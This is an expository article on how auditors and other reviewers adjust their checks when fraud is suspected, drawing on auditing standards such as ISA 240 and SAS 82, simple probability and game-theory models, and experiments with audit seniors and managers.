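# Whether human reviewers adjust their checks when deception is suspected

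## Reviewers, fraud signals and the parts of a check that can change

A reviewer is a person who checks work or claims produced by someone or something else. Auditors review company accounts, journal editors review manuscripts, software maintainers review contributed code, and evaluators review the behaviour of AI systems. Much of this checking is meant to catch honest mistakes, but sometimes a reviewer has reason to suspect deception. The reviewer can then do more of the usual checking, check in a different way, or carry on as before.

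Financial auditing has detailed written rules for suspected deception, and its terms are precise enough to describe reviewers in other fields. In a financial audit, an accountant independent of the company examines the financial statements that investors and lenders rely on, and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is a wrong or missing item, and it is material if it is important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the statements. Auditors rarely look at every transaction. They test a selection, compare records with one another and with physical goods, and question staff. They aim for "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of the Auditor* (2024) explains that in the United States this duty covers misstatements from both error and fraud, although the company's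 management is mainly responsible for preventing both.

### Why a test for errors can miss a fraud

An error is an unintentional misstatement. *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised international standard ISA 240 as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, defines fraud as an intentional act involving "the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". The two forms auditors look for are false reporting, such as inflated sales, and theft of the company's assets.

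Suppose a clerk types a sale of £4,500 into the ledger as £5,400. The delivery note still has the right figure, so an auditor who compares the two documents finds the mismatch. Now suppose a sales manager invents the whole sale and forges a delivery note to go with it. The two documents agree, and comparing them makes the auditor more confident in the sale. The check fails because the manager, unlike the clerk, anticipated it and forged the note to pass.

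ISA 240 warns auditors that procedures effective against error may not work against fraud. Its guidance mentions forgery, transactions that staff deliberately leave out of the books, and lies told directly to the auditor. Collusion makes fraud harder to detect, because two people who support each other's false account can make bad evidence look persuasive. The standard also treats fraud by managers as more likely to be missed than fraud by ordinary employees, because managers can alter records and override the controls that would stop other staff.

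Asking the supposed customer would expose the invented sale. Source evidence comes from the original record or an independent party rather than from the account of the person under review. It can also be unreliable. If the sales manager posts the auditor's letter, they may also write the reply, so auditors must keep control of the request. Under ISA 240, they should be wary of a reply that comes from an unfamiliar email address or without the original message attached. A friendly customer can also lie.

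### Fraud signals and professional scepticism

A fraud signal is information that makes deception more likely than usual. Some signals are only background conditions, which auditors call fraud risk factors. These are a pressure or incentive to cheat, an opportunity to do it, or an attitude that would excuse it. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on a sales target has an incentive to cheat. Such factors are common in honest companies too, but they matter because they have often been present where frauds took place. Other signals are anomalies in the evidence, such as missing documents, photocopies where originals should exist, or customer debts that grow faster than sales. Allegations are a third kind of signal. An auditor who learns of an allegation must treat it as suspected fraud, whoever made it, and then has further duties.

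Auditors are supposed to respond to all of this with professional scepticism. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards, which define scepticism as a combination of a questioning mind, alertness to conditions that may point to misstatement, and a critical assessment of evidence. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) reproduces this definition. The definition describes an attitude and names no particular test, so an auditor can be thoroughly sceptical while carrying out the same tests as last year.

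### Nature, timing and extent

Reviewers usually start from a standard programme, the list of tests they would carry out whatever the assessed risk of deception. In auditing, the rules fix part of that list. Under ISA 240, auditors must test journal entries, the individual postings that make up a company's books, however low they judge the risk that management has overridden controls. A response to a fraud signal is a departure from the programme, so carrying out these required tests does not count as one. Under auditing standards, three things about a test can change.

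The nature of a check is the kind of test used. An auditor who normally compares invoices with the ledger might instead write to the customer and ask whether the sale took place. The wording of the request also matters. Managers under pressure to meet an earnings forecast sometimes make real sales with an undisclosed promise that the buyer may return the goods, so the company may not be entitled to count the money as revenue yet. If the auditor asks only about the amount, the customer would truthfully confirm it. ISA 240 therefore suggests asking about the date, the delivery terms and any right of return. Its possible procedures also include asking customers to confirm that no side agreement exists.

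Timing is when the test happens. If a warehouse manager knows the date of the annual stock count, he or she can fill gaps on the shelves with boxes from a second site before the auditor arrives. An unannounced count removes that opportunity, as does counting every site on the same day, which the standard offers as an alternative.

Extent is how much testing the auditor does, such as how many entries they sample. If one in every hundred entries in a large ledger is false, a random sample of 60 has about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one false entry, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. But if the auditor tests entries by looking at delivery notes, and each false entry has a convincing forged one, the false entries will pass even when they are sampled, however large the sample is.

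ISA 240 does not specify which of the three auditors should change. A companion standard, ISA 330, requires more persuasive evidence where the assessed risk is higher. Under the guidance in ISA 240, auditors may get it by collecting more evidence or by finding evidence that is more relevant and reliable, for example from third parties. Both count as responses, and in experiments auditors have often made their tests larger without changing the type of test.

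### Four steps from signal to detection

To uncover a fraud after a signal appears, a reviewer has to notice the signal, judge that the risk of deception is higher than usual, change the check, and find the deception with the changed check. Barnett, Brown and colleagues (1998), in *The CPA as Fraud-Buster*, give a teaching case that includes all four steps. They wrote it to illustrate an American standard, so it shows how the steps fit together but not how often auditors complete them.

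The client is a lumber wholesaler with about $2.1 million in sales and a branch 180 miles from its main store. The audit partner, Julie Jones, sends an assistant to the branch. He returns after three days and reports nothing unusual, although his papers contain a $90,000 adjustment to the customer accounts and a bad-debt write-off rate far above the main store's. The branch manager had told him the branch had relaxed its credit terms to attract customers, and he wrote this down but never compared the two write-off rates. Barnett and colleagues suggest he may not have known what to watch for.

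Jones notices both items when she reads the file. While planning the audit, she had also recorded that the branch manager dominated the branch and could probably override its controls. Despite these signals, she judges the risk to be low at first because she is fairly confident that customers will pay the debts still on the books. She changes her mind after a chance remark to the controller at the main store, who has never heard of any relaxed credit policy and tells her that the company has, if anything, tightened its terms.

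Jones's team changes the check only at this point, asking selected customers about their purchases and payments and tracing the payments through the company's books. The dates customers give for their payments are earlier than the dates in the records, and the accounts contain an unusual number of credits with no matching cash receipts. The branch manager had been stealing customers' payments and writing off their debts to hide the theft. Asking him more questions would probably have produced more explanations, but the customers had no reason to protect him.

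A reviewer who succeeds at one step can still fail at the next. The assistant had the figures in front of him and did not see a signal. Jones saw it but at first judged it harmless. If she had then doubled the number of branch records in the sample but accepted the manager's word on each, she would have changed the check and quite possibly found nothing. If a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step after completing the ones before it, the chance of completing all four is about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

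Most studies observe only some of the steps between a reviewer noticing a fraud signal and detecting the fraud. An experiment in which auditors rate the risk of fraud on a scale measures only their judgement. One that records the tests they plan can show whether they changed the check, but it can measure detection only if there is a fraud for those tests to find. Researchers also can't safely infer the earlier steps from a detected fraud. The Center for Audit Quality notes that whistleblower tips are among the most common ways frauds first come to light, so a fraud can surface even when the reviewer missed every signal.

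### The auditing rules since 1997

The case of the lumber wholesaler was written to explain SAS 82, a Statement on Auditing Standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in 1997 for audits of periods ending on or after 15 December of that year. Under its predecessor, SAS 53, auditors were to assess the risk of errors and irregularities together. SAS 82 required them to assess the risk of fraud specifically, respond to it, and document both the risk factors they found and their response. They did not have to express the risk as a number or a grade. Auditors were to consider the risk factors, assess the risk and develop a response, repeating these three steps as new information came in, though no rule could guarantee the fourth step, detection.

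SAS 99 followed in 2002. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditors’ Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2003), the standard required members of an audit team to meet and discuss how someone at the client might commit and conceal a fraud. One suggested prompt was to imagine being the bookkeeper and work out how to embezzle without getting caught. Auditors also had to question people outside the accounting department, ordinarily presume a risk of fraud in how the company recorded revenue, and always treat management override as a risk. They had to vary their procedures unpredictably from year to year, on the reasoning that successful fraudsters know the usual tests and hide things where auditors are least likely to look.

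ISA 240 is the international counterpart. The IAASB issued its latest revision in July 2025. The revision takes effect for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). Britain's regulator, the FRC, has adopted the same date for its own version, *ISA (UK) 240*. The IAASB has encouraged countries to adopt the revision early, but the research published so far overwhelmingly describes auditors working under older rules.

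The IAASB lists stronger requirements for responding to fraud risk, which cover testing journal entries, reviewing management's estimates for bias, and building unpredictability into audit procedures. Auditors must not design their tests in a way that favours evidence supporting management. Before finishing, they must reconsider whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence to address those risks. When they come across a suspected fraud, they must learn enough about it to determine its effect on the audit. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the partner in charge must then decide whether further procedures are needed.

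Under the previous version, auditors had to stay sceptical despite their past experience of management's honesty, and could accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The board also removed the wording about past experience and about accepting documents because, according to the IAASB staff paper, both phrases risked undermining scepticism. The second remains a general principle in another standard, ISA 200, so an auditor with no reason for doubt may still accept a document as genuine.

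These rules leave much to reviewers' judgement, including how unpredictable to be and whether a suspicion calls for a different kind of test or just a bigger one. Only evidence can establish whether reviewers change their checks when they meet a fraud signal, and whether those changes make them more likely to find the deception.

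## What theory says a reviewer should do when deception is likely

To judge whether reviewers respond well to a fraud signal, we need some idea of what a good response is. Probability theory, game theory and signal detection theory each supply part of the answer. The three models below use round numbers for illustration, not data from a real audit.

### An illustrative sampling model

Suppose 5 per cent of a company's invoices are false. An auditor can compare an invoice with the company's own papers, such as the order and the delivery note, but this catches a false invoice only 2 per cent of the time because the deceiver has forged those papers too. Asking the customer catches a false invoice 60 per cent of the time. It misses the rest because some customers don't reply, don't remember, or are helping the deceiver.

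Call the share of false invoices *p*, the chance that a check catches a false invoice *d*, and the number of invoices checked *n*. One check produces a catch only if the invoice is false and the check works, which has probability *pd*. It finds nothing with probability 1 − *pd*. If the checks are independent of one another, all of them find nothing with probability (1 − *pd*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catch is

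1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

For the company's papers, *pd* is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. For customers it is 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03.

| Type of check | Invoices checked | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own papers | 25 | 2.5% |
| Company's own papers | 100 | 9.5% |
| Asking the customer | 25 | 53% |

An auditor who quadruples the number of paper checks still has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. Matching 25 customer enquiries would take about 760 paper checks, so asking customers is the better choice here unless each enquiry costs more than about 30 times as much as a paper check.

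A fraud signal is evidence that *p* may be higher than usual. It doesn't change *d*, because a forged delivery note looks just as genuine to a worried auditor. Simon makes a similar point about risk ratings in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors’ Identification* (2008). Auditors may distrust the managers and rate the overall risk of fraud as high, but still not know how or where the managers are most likely committing it. Simon's remedy is to connect odd facts to what management wants. For example, a company might sharply raise several customers' credit limits without setting aside more for bad debts. If its managers want to continue a run of rising profits, they may be selling to customers who are unlikely to pay and deliberately understating the losses. The auditor can then test something specific, such as whether those customers can pay.

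The formula also overstates the value of large samples, because it treats each forgery as a separate chance to catch the deceiver, when often one person forges all the papers. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that this person is careless, so that any false invoice the auditor checks reveals the fraud, and a 98 per cent chance that every forgery passes. A check on a false invoice still works 2 per cent of the time on average, but 100 paper checks uncover the fraud only about 2 per cent of the time, and checking every invoice would do no better. Customer enquiries have a similar limit if the deceiver has recruited the customers as a group. Once either method reaches its limit, only a different kind of check can improve the chance of detection.

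### An illustrative inspection game

The sampling model holds *p* and *d* fixed. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a clerk doesn't mistype more invoices when the auditor stops looking. In *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019) point out that it would be naive to assume the same of fraud, because a client's willingness to commit it depends on what the auditor does. Game theory studies such situations, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the branch that deals with inspectors to work on arms control in the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to auditing and environmental monitoring, where the inspected party can also manipulate the data and the inspector can't check everything.

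In a simple version, the reviewer loses 1 by checking and 10 by missing a fraud. A check always exposes fraud. The deceiver gains 4 from a missed fraud, loses 6 if caught, and gets nothing by staying honest.

| | Fraud | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks | Reviewer −1, deceiver −6 | Reviewer −1, deceiver 0 |
| Reviewer does not check | Reviewer −10, deceiver +4 | Reviewer 0, deceiver 0 |

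If the reviewer always checks, the deceiver stays honest and the checks waste money. If the reviewer never checks, the deceiver cheats and the reviewer would do better to check. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides act at random.

Let *f* be the probability of fraud and *c* the probability of a check. The reviewer loses 1 by checking and an average of 10*f* by not checking, so the two choices are equally good when *f* is 0.10. The deceiver gains an average of 4(1 − *c*) − 6*c*, or 4 − 10*c*, from fraud and zero from honesty, so these are equally good when *c* is 0.40. In equilibrium, the deceiver commits fraud 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer checks 40 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent of cases contain undetected fraud.

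Harsher penalties do not reduce fraud in this equilibrium. If the deceiver's loss when caught rises from 6 to 16, the reviewer needs to check only 20 per cent of cases, but the fraud rate stays at 10 per cent. Halving the cost of a check reduces the fraud rate to 5 per cent.

Checking 40 per cent of cases works only if the deceiver can't tell which ones. A reviewer who always picks the largest 40 per cent of invoices does the same amount of work, but a deceiver who knows the rule can keep the false invoices small and gain 4 every time. *Strategic Fraud* (2010), a blog post on accounting fraud, describes how HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, generated more than 125,000 fictitious transactions a quarter at the height of its fraud, all below the value its auditor treated as significant. Testing more transactions above that value could not have found any of them.

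Concentrating checks on the riskiest areas can create the same weakness. Auditors normally do this, and *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* explains that managers can exploit it by misstating accounts that look safe. Suppose 50 accounts look risky, 50 look safe, and the reviewer has time to check 40. If the reviewer checks only risky accounts, 80 per cent of them are covered but none of the others are, so the deceiver uses an account that looks safe. Honest mistakes may well be more common in the risky accounts, which is a reason to check them more often, but the reviewer also has to check some of the others unpredictably.

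A reviewer can announce how many cases they will check while keeping the choice of cases secret. If the reviewer credibly promises to check 41 per cent at random, the deceiver's expected gain from fraud is 4 × 0.59 − 6 × 0.41, or −0.1, so honesty is better. The reviewer's average loss is then 0.41, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without a promise. Avenhaus and his co-authors call this leadership. But once everyone is honest, the reviewer is tempted to skip the checks. A compulsory standard programme could make the promise easier to believe. Openness may not suit every setting. *Ambiguity and enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2022), a theoretical analysis of policing, finds that whether agencies should reveal or hide how they allocate their resources depends on the criminals.

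Some evidence suggests that managers react to the kind of check they expect. Chen, Kelly and Salterio asked 171 managers to imagine that their division faced a less rigorous audit than the year before, and then told them how auditors were treating other divisions. According to the Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest*, participants manipulated earnings less when auditors elsewhere had started seeking outside verification of managers' claims. Auditors checking a larger sample reduced manipulation only when they also became more sceptical. The experiment measured deterrence in an imagined audit, so it doesn't establish which check would have caught more fraud.

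The inspection game also assumes that the reviewer wants to find the fraud. Dassiou and Glycopantis drop this assumption and let the client offer a bribe. If the bribe is worth more to the auditor than the reward for exposing fraud, then in the only credible equilibrium of their game, the client commits fraud and the auditor takes the bribe. If the reward is larger, the client stays honest in every credible equilibrium. They think of the reward mainly as a better reputation, which brings higher fees.

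### Orders of strategic reasoning

In an equilibrium, both sides have fully worked out each other's incentives, but real reviewers may do this only partly. Researchers describe the depth of their reasoning as orders of strategic reasoning, which the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* defines for auditors.

With zero-order reasoning, auditors follow standard procedures and think about their own incentives, such as finishing efficiently. An auditor might compare every invoice above £10,000 with its delivery note because this covers most of the money quickly. With first-order reasoning, auditors consider how managers might manipulate the accounts. A sales manager could forge delivery notes or keep false invoices below £10,000, so the auditor writes to some customers with small invoices. With second-order reasoning, auditors also consider how managers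 would react to the audit plan. A sales manager who expects letters to customers may arrange for a friend to confirm the sales, so the auditor might look up the customer independently and trace the payment to a bank account.

The sales manager can try to anticipate this too, and the guessing could go on for ever unless the reviewer checks at random. In the inspection game, a deceiver who knows that the reviewer checks a random 40 per cent of cases gains nothing by trying to outguess the reviewer.

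Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Using Game Theory and Strategic Reasoning Concepts to Prevent and Detect Fraud*, reviewed research from game theory, psychology and auditing. They argued for changes to auditing standards that would help auditors reason strategically when they assess the risk of fraud, plan their tests and carry them out.

*An Experimental Investigation of Auditor-Auditee Interaction Under Ambiguity* (Zimbelman and Waller, 1999) studied how auditors and auditees interact in the laboratory. Later experiments tested whether prompting auditors to reason strategically improves their planning. *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures* (Hoffman and Zimbelman, 2009) found that it does.

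Strategic auditors may also deter some frauds and make the rest harder to find. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) reports on a study by Chez Sealy and Chad Simon, in which managers were less likely to commit fraud when they knew the auditors reasoned strategically, but expected to put more effort into hiding any fraud they did commit. In the sampling model, if better concealment cut the success rate of customer enquiries from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance that 25 enquiries would catch anything would fall from 53 to about 31 per cent.

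### An illustrative signal detection model

In the first two models, a check never makes an honest person look guilty, but real evidence is often ambiguous, so the reviewer has to decide how much doubt is enough to call something deceptive. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect this decision: discrimination, which is the ability to tell deceptive cases from honest ones, and response bias, which is the general readiness to call a case deceptive.

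Suppose a reviewer judges 100 lies and 100 true statements. Without a warning, the reviewer labels 40 of the lies and 30 of the true statements as lies. After a warning, these figures rise to 60 and 50. The reviewer makes 110 correct judgements out of 200, or 55 per cent, both before the warning (40 + 70) and after it (60 + 50), so the reviewer has become readier to say "lie" without getting better at telling lies from truths.

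The usual measure of discrimination, *d′* ("d-prime"), gives nearly the same result. In the model behind it, each statement arouses some amount of suspicion, and the amounts for lies and for truths each follow a bell curve. *d′* is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. Here it is 0.27 before the warning and 0.25 after. Psychologists have used such measures to study how suspicion affects real people's judgements.

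Suspecting lies more readily can still be sensible. With the same rates, among 1,000 statements of which 100 are lies, the warned reviewer catches 20 more lies and wrongly accuses 180 more honest people. If a missed lie does ten times as much harm as a false accusation, the change is just worth it, because it prevents as much harm as 200 false accusations would do and causes 180. If the ratio is only five to one, it prevents the equivalent of 100 and makes things worse.

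Companies that use fraud-detection software face the same choice when they set how easily it raises an alarm. *Configuration of Detection Software* compares choosing the setting with decision theory, which assumes that fraudsters won't react to it, and with game theory, which accounts for their reactions. A setting that works well on past frauds may do worse once fraudsters learn what triggers an alarm.

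A reviewer usually needs better evidence to tell lies from truths more accurately. If the warning had led the reviewer to ask customers, and their answers had raised the number of lies caught to 60 while false accusations stayed at 30, accuracy would have risen to 65 per cent.

### When keeping the standard programme is rational

The costs in the inspection game also give a rule for a single decision when the reviewer takes the probability of fraud as given. An extra check is worth making if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 10, the probability of fraud multiplied by the chance that the check catches it must be above 0.10.

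A perfect check is then worth making if the probability of fraud is above 10 per cent, and a check that catches 60 per cent of frauds is worth making if the probability is above about 17 per cent. A check that catches 2 per cent is never worth making, because even if fraud were certain, it would prevent an average loss of only 0.2 at a cost of 1. So a reviewer who is convinced something is wrong can be right to refuse a bigger sample of the same papers, as long as they look for a better check.

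Many signals are too weak on their own to justify any extra check. Suppose 2 per cent of companies commit fraud, and a risk factor is present in 40 per cent of those companies and 20 per cent of honest ones. Among 1,000 companies, 8 fraudulent and 196 honest ones would have it. The chance that a company with the risk factor is committing fraud is 8 in 204, or about 4 per cent, which is too low to justify even a perfect check. But two independent signals of this strength raise the probability to about 8 per cent, and three raise it to about 14 per cent, so a reviewer who dismisses each one separately could miss a good reason to act.

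The standard programme may also be strong enough already. In the sampling model, an auditor who routinely asks 100 customers has a 95 per cent chance of detecting deception at least once, and asking another 25 would add less than three percentage points.

Even a justified check will often find nothing. When the probability of fraud is 14 per cent, a perfect check finds nothing 86 per cent of the time. The research abstract reproduced by Shipman (2021) uses the term "costly skepticism" for extra scepticism that is appropriate at the time but adds costs and identifies no misstatement. A supervisor who looks only at the result may see such a check as a waste of money, which gives the reviewer a reason to avoid the next one.

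The answer also depends on who bears the loss. Investors and lenders may suffer most of the harm from a missed fraud, while the reviewer pays for the check. If only 3 of the 10 units of loss fall on the reviewer, even a perfect check is worthwhile for the reviewer only when the probability of fraud is above 33 per cent. Between 10 and 33 per cent, keeping the standard programme is rational for the reviewer but harms the people who rely on the review.

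## Experiments that tell auditors the risk of fraud is high

When an auditor expands a test during a real audit, outsiders can seldom tell what prompted the change or whether there was any fraud to find. Experiments avoid both problems. Researchers describe an imaginary company, often based on a real fraud case, and give auditors its background, its accounts and a list of tests. Typically, only some of the auditors see a version that includes a sign of fraud. All then rate the risk of fraud and say how they would change the tests. If the researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute differences between the groups' plans to that sign.

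Nobody carries out the planned tests, so researchers have to estimate whether a plan would have worked, often by comparing it with what experts recommend.

### Larger tests of the same kind

Zimbelman's *The Effects of SAS No. 82 on Auditors' Attention to Fraud Risk* (1997) studied how SAS 82's separate assessment of fraud risk would affect auditors' judgements and plans. Enget's doctoral dissertation, *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments* (2015), reviews many of these experiments and reports that auditors who rated fraud risk separately spent more time reading the warning signs in the case. The extra reading time shows that they paid attention to the signs, but not that they changed their tests.

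Glover and colleagues (2003) repeated the experiment once SAS 82 was in force. They found that auditors had become more likely to expand their tests when the risk of fraud was high, but found no evidence that auditors changed the nature of the tests. The two experiments took place years apart, so lawsuits or new training at the firms, rather than the standard, may explain some of the difference.

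A larger sample is also an easy way to comply with SAS 82. By changing one number in the file, the auditor both responds to the risk and documents the response, without having to work out what the fraud might look like.

Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors’ Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, extended the idea of separate assessment in an experiment with 52 audit managers. Some rated the incentives, opportunities and attitudes at the company before giving an overall rating, and the rest gave only the overall rating. Managers who gave the separate ratings were more sensitive to incentives and opportunities, but only when these indicated low risk. When they indicated high risk, where a response to fraud matters most, the two groups were equally sensitive.

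### Checklists and standard programmes

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, based their case on an enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. In the early 1990s, a medical products company had inflated its revenue through channel stuffing and bill-and-hold sales. Channel stuffing means pushing more goods onto distributors than they can sell, so that the sales count in the current period. In a bill-and-hold sale, a company invoices a customer for goods that stay in its own warehouse.

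Channel stuffing is hard to catch with routine tests because the usual documents can all be genuine. The distributor ordered and received the goods, so the invoice matches the delivery note. The problem may be a side agreement on returns or payment, which an auditor could uncover by asking the distributor about the terms or looking for a wave of returns after the year end.

The 69 auditors in the experiment worked for large international firms and had 9.7 years' experience on average. Asare and Wright gave some of them a standard checklist, organised by the SAS 82 risk categories, to rate the risk of fraud, and gave the others no checklist. They then gave some auditors a standard audit programme to adapt, while the rest designed their tests without one. The researchers compared the resulting plans with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

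Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, even though the company in the case had committed fraud. SAS 82 lists more than 40 risk factors, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Even a fraudulent company is unlikely to show most of them, so an auditor who answers "no" to most of the list may feel reassured. Zimbelman also complains, in BYU News' *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*, that the checklists firms drew up under SAS 82 made auditors concentrate too much on executives' attitudes and characters and neglect other factors.

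As Enget points out, Asare and Wright had no honest company for comparison. Their results therefore don't show that auditors recognise fraud better without a checklist. Auditors without one may have been better at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones, or they may have been more willing to suspect any company.

Both seniors, who run much of the daily work, and the managers above them proposed less effective tests when they adapted a standard programme than when they started from nothing. The programme also didn't make them more willing to consult fraud specialists. An auditor who goes down a list deciding what to do about each test can easily overlook a test that isn't on it. Firms still have good reasons to use standard programmes, since they save time and steer staff towards proven procedures.

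Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher were more inclined to consult fraud specialists, but they did not design more effective tests. Consulting a specialist is a real response to the higher risk and may lead to a different kind of check. However, auditors in an experiment can ask for a specialist without having to pay the fee from an audit budget.

### A warning that made the plans worse

Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011), in *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?*, gave an adapted version of the same case to 54 audit seniors with just over three years' experience on average. Seniors do much of the planning and filter the evidence that managers and partners see. Every participant received a standard programme for testing revenue and enough clues to work out that the company might be using channel stuffing and bill-and-hold sales with a small group of distributors.

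The researchers varied what the seniors knew about the company's internal controls. One group read that the results of the control tests were not available yet. The other read that the tests had found a material weakness in how the company recorded revenue, along with a description of the flaw. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough to let a material misstatement through. Goizueta Newsroom's *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012), a summary from Kadous's business school, explains that this weakness was unrelated to the fraud in the case.

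The seniors could omit each test, keep it, enlarge the sample, target the sample at particular transactions, or change the test in some other way. They could also add their own tests. This let the researchers distinguish larger samples from better-targeted ones, which they could not have done by counting planned hours.

The seniors who read about the weakness rated the risk of fraud higher, saw more need to consult a risk management partner, and made significantly more changes to the programme. But their programmes were of lower quality. Most of the changes were indiscriminate increases in sample size, and few seniors directed their samples or tests at a specific risk.

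The warned seniors' larger samples took more time and were no more effective at uncovering the fraud, so the extra effort was wasted. That makes their plans worse if quality includes efficiency, but the experiment doesn't show that they were less likely to catch the fraud than seniors who had no warning.

Suppose the company has 400 customers and the fraud involves four distributors. An auditor who selects 40 customers at random has about a one-in-three chance of including any of the four. Selecting 80 raises the chance to about 59 per cent but doubles the work. An auditor who notices that four distributors placed unusually large orders in the last week of the year can select those four. Even then, comparing their invoices with genuine delivery notes would not reveal the fraud, so the auditor would need to change the test as well as the sample.

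Hammersley and her co-authors could not explain why the warned seniors planned worse. Enget notes that the warning did not lead them to think of more ways the company might be committing fraud. Perhaps they attributed their unease to the weakness and responded by testing more revenue in general. Their plans also had some merit, because a flaw in recording revenue can let honest errors through, and a larger sample is a sensible way to look for those. A score based on how well a plan would catch the distributor scheme does not measure that benefit.

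The result therefore applies to a warning that was true but concerned the wrong area. A warning about the distributors might have had the opposite effect, since seniors who identified more risk factors in the area of the fraud tended to write better programmes. But the researchers did not control how many risk factors each senior identified, so abler seniors may have both spotted more of them and written better programmes.

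### From general suspicion to a particular fraud

Hammersley's *Review and Model of Auditor Judgments in Fraud-Related Planning Tasks* (2010; journal version 2011) gives a broader account of how auditors plan for fraud. As Enget describes the model, an auditor notices clues, compares them with known patterns of fraud, and forms a hypothesis about how someone could be committing fraud at the company. The auditor uses the hypothesis to choose tests and revises it as more clues appear. Hammersley expected auditors to do this better if they had more experience of fraud, were better at solving problems, and were more motivated to find the truth.

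In the model, clues can be general or specific. A bonus that depends on profits is a general clue, because it makes fraud more likely without indicating how anyone would commit it. A surge in orders from four distributors just before the year end is a specific clue, because it suggests channel stuffing, which auditors can check for by asking about returns.

This distinction makes the early results look less damning. Enget lists the experiments by Zimbelman and by Glover and colleagues among those that mostly used general clues. Their auditors may have had little basis for choosing one new test over another, so it is understandable that they chose larger samples. The auditors in the medical products case had much better clues, but the seniors still relied on larger samples, so a shortage of clues cannot fully explain that response. Hammersley concluded from her review that auditors usually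 recognise the risk, and may see that it calls for extra work, but cannot design tests that would detect the particular fraud.

Other studies also suggest that an overall risk rating is a poor guide to what an auditor will do. Bedard and Graham (2002) asked auditors about their actual clients and found that decisions to test particular figures were more closely related to the specific risk factors the auditors had identified than to their risk ratings. *The Effects of Fraud Risk Factors and Client Characteristics on Audit Procedures* (2015), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, found that neither strong pressures to commit fraud nor ample opportunities for it significantly changed auditors' risk ratings or planned effort.

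Auditors change the nature of their tests in some conditions. Popova (2018), in *Integration of Fraud Risk in the Risk of Material Misstatement*, gave participants a case with either a high or a low risk of fraud. She also varied how they broke down the risk of a misstatement. One group used the traditional categories, which include the risk that the company's controls will fail as well as the risk of fraud. The other rated only the risk of error and the risk of fraud. Both groups were about equally sensitive to the level of risk, but when the risk of fraud was high, the group that separated error from fraud added more tests from outside the standard programme and assigned more experienced staff.

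Familiarity with the client's industry may also affect how auditors adjust their checks. Enget cites an experiment by Low (2004) in which industry specialists changed the nature of their audit programmes more than other auditors did. Low studied audit risk in general, so the specialists may have been responding to the risk of error as much as to the risk of fraud.

Enget's own experiment measured separately how well participants rated fraud risk and how well they planned a response. About 40 auditors and 10 forensic professionals, who investigate fraud, read a case either with or without fraud. Enget compared their answers with those of a four-member panel. Participants with a fraud qualification, such as Certified Fraud Examiner, rated the risk more accurately, but they did not plan better and tended to over-audit. Experience with fraud-related tasks was associated with better planning but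 not with more accurate risk ratings. These patterns are tentative because the experiment had only about 50 participants, and their many kinds of training and experience overlapped.

### Trust, extra evidence and higher fees

Telling auditors about the risk of fraud can also change how much they believe the client. Payne and Ramsay (2005), in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, led some auditors to expect a low risk of fraud and others to expect a moderate or high one, and gave a control group no information about the risk. They then measured how truthful the auditors thought the client was. Overall, auditors who expected a low risk were the least sceptical, and those who expected a moderate or high risk were the most. Among seniors, however, a high-risk assessment made no difference compared with no assessment. Seniors were also less sceptical than more junior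 staff.

If seniors respond to reassurance but not to a warning, a wrong "low risk" label at the planning stage could do more harm than a correct "high risk" label does good. Payne and Ramsay acknowledge that people disagree about what professional scepticism means. They also measured beliefs about the client, not the choice of tests.

Knapp and Knapp (2001) studied whether it helps to mention fraud explicitly. Enget reports that their participants performed analytical procedures, looking for figures that didn't fit together, such as sales that rise while delivery costs fall. Managers rated the risk of fraud higher when the case contained a fraud than when it did not, while seniors' ratings hardly differed. Both groups' ratings were more accurate when the researchers told them that the purpose was to assess fraud risk. Because the experiment included a case without fraud, the instruction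 seems to have helped auditors tell the cases apart, and not just made them more suspicious. This is more encouraging than the result with the material weakness, where seniors had a particular flaw to think about and the fraud lay elsewhere, whereas Knapp and Knapp told auditors what to look for and left them to find it. But Knapp and Knapp's result concerns risk ratings, so the auditors might still have responded with larger samples.

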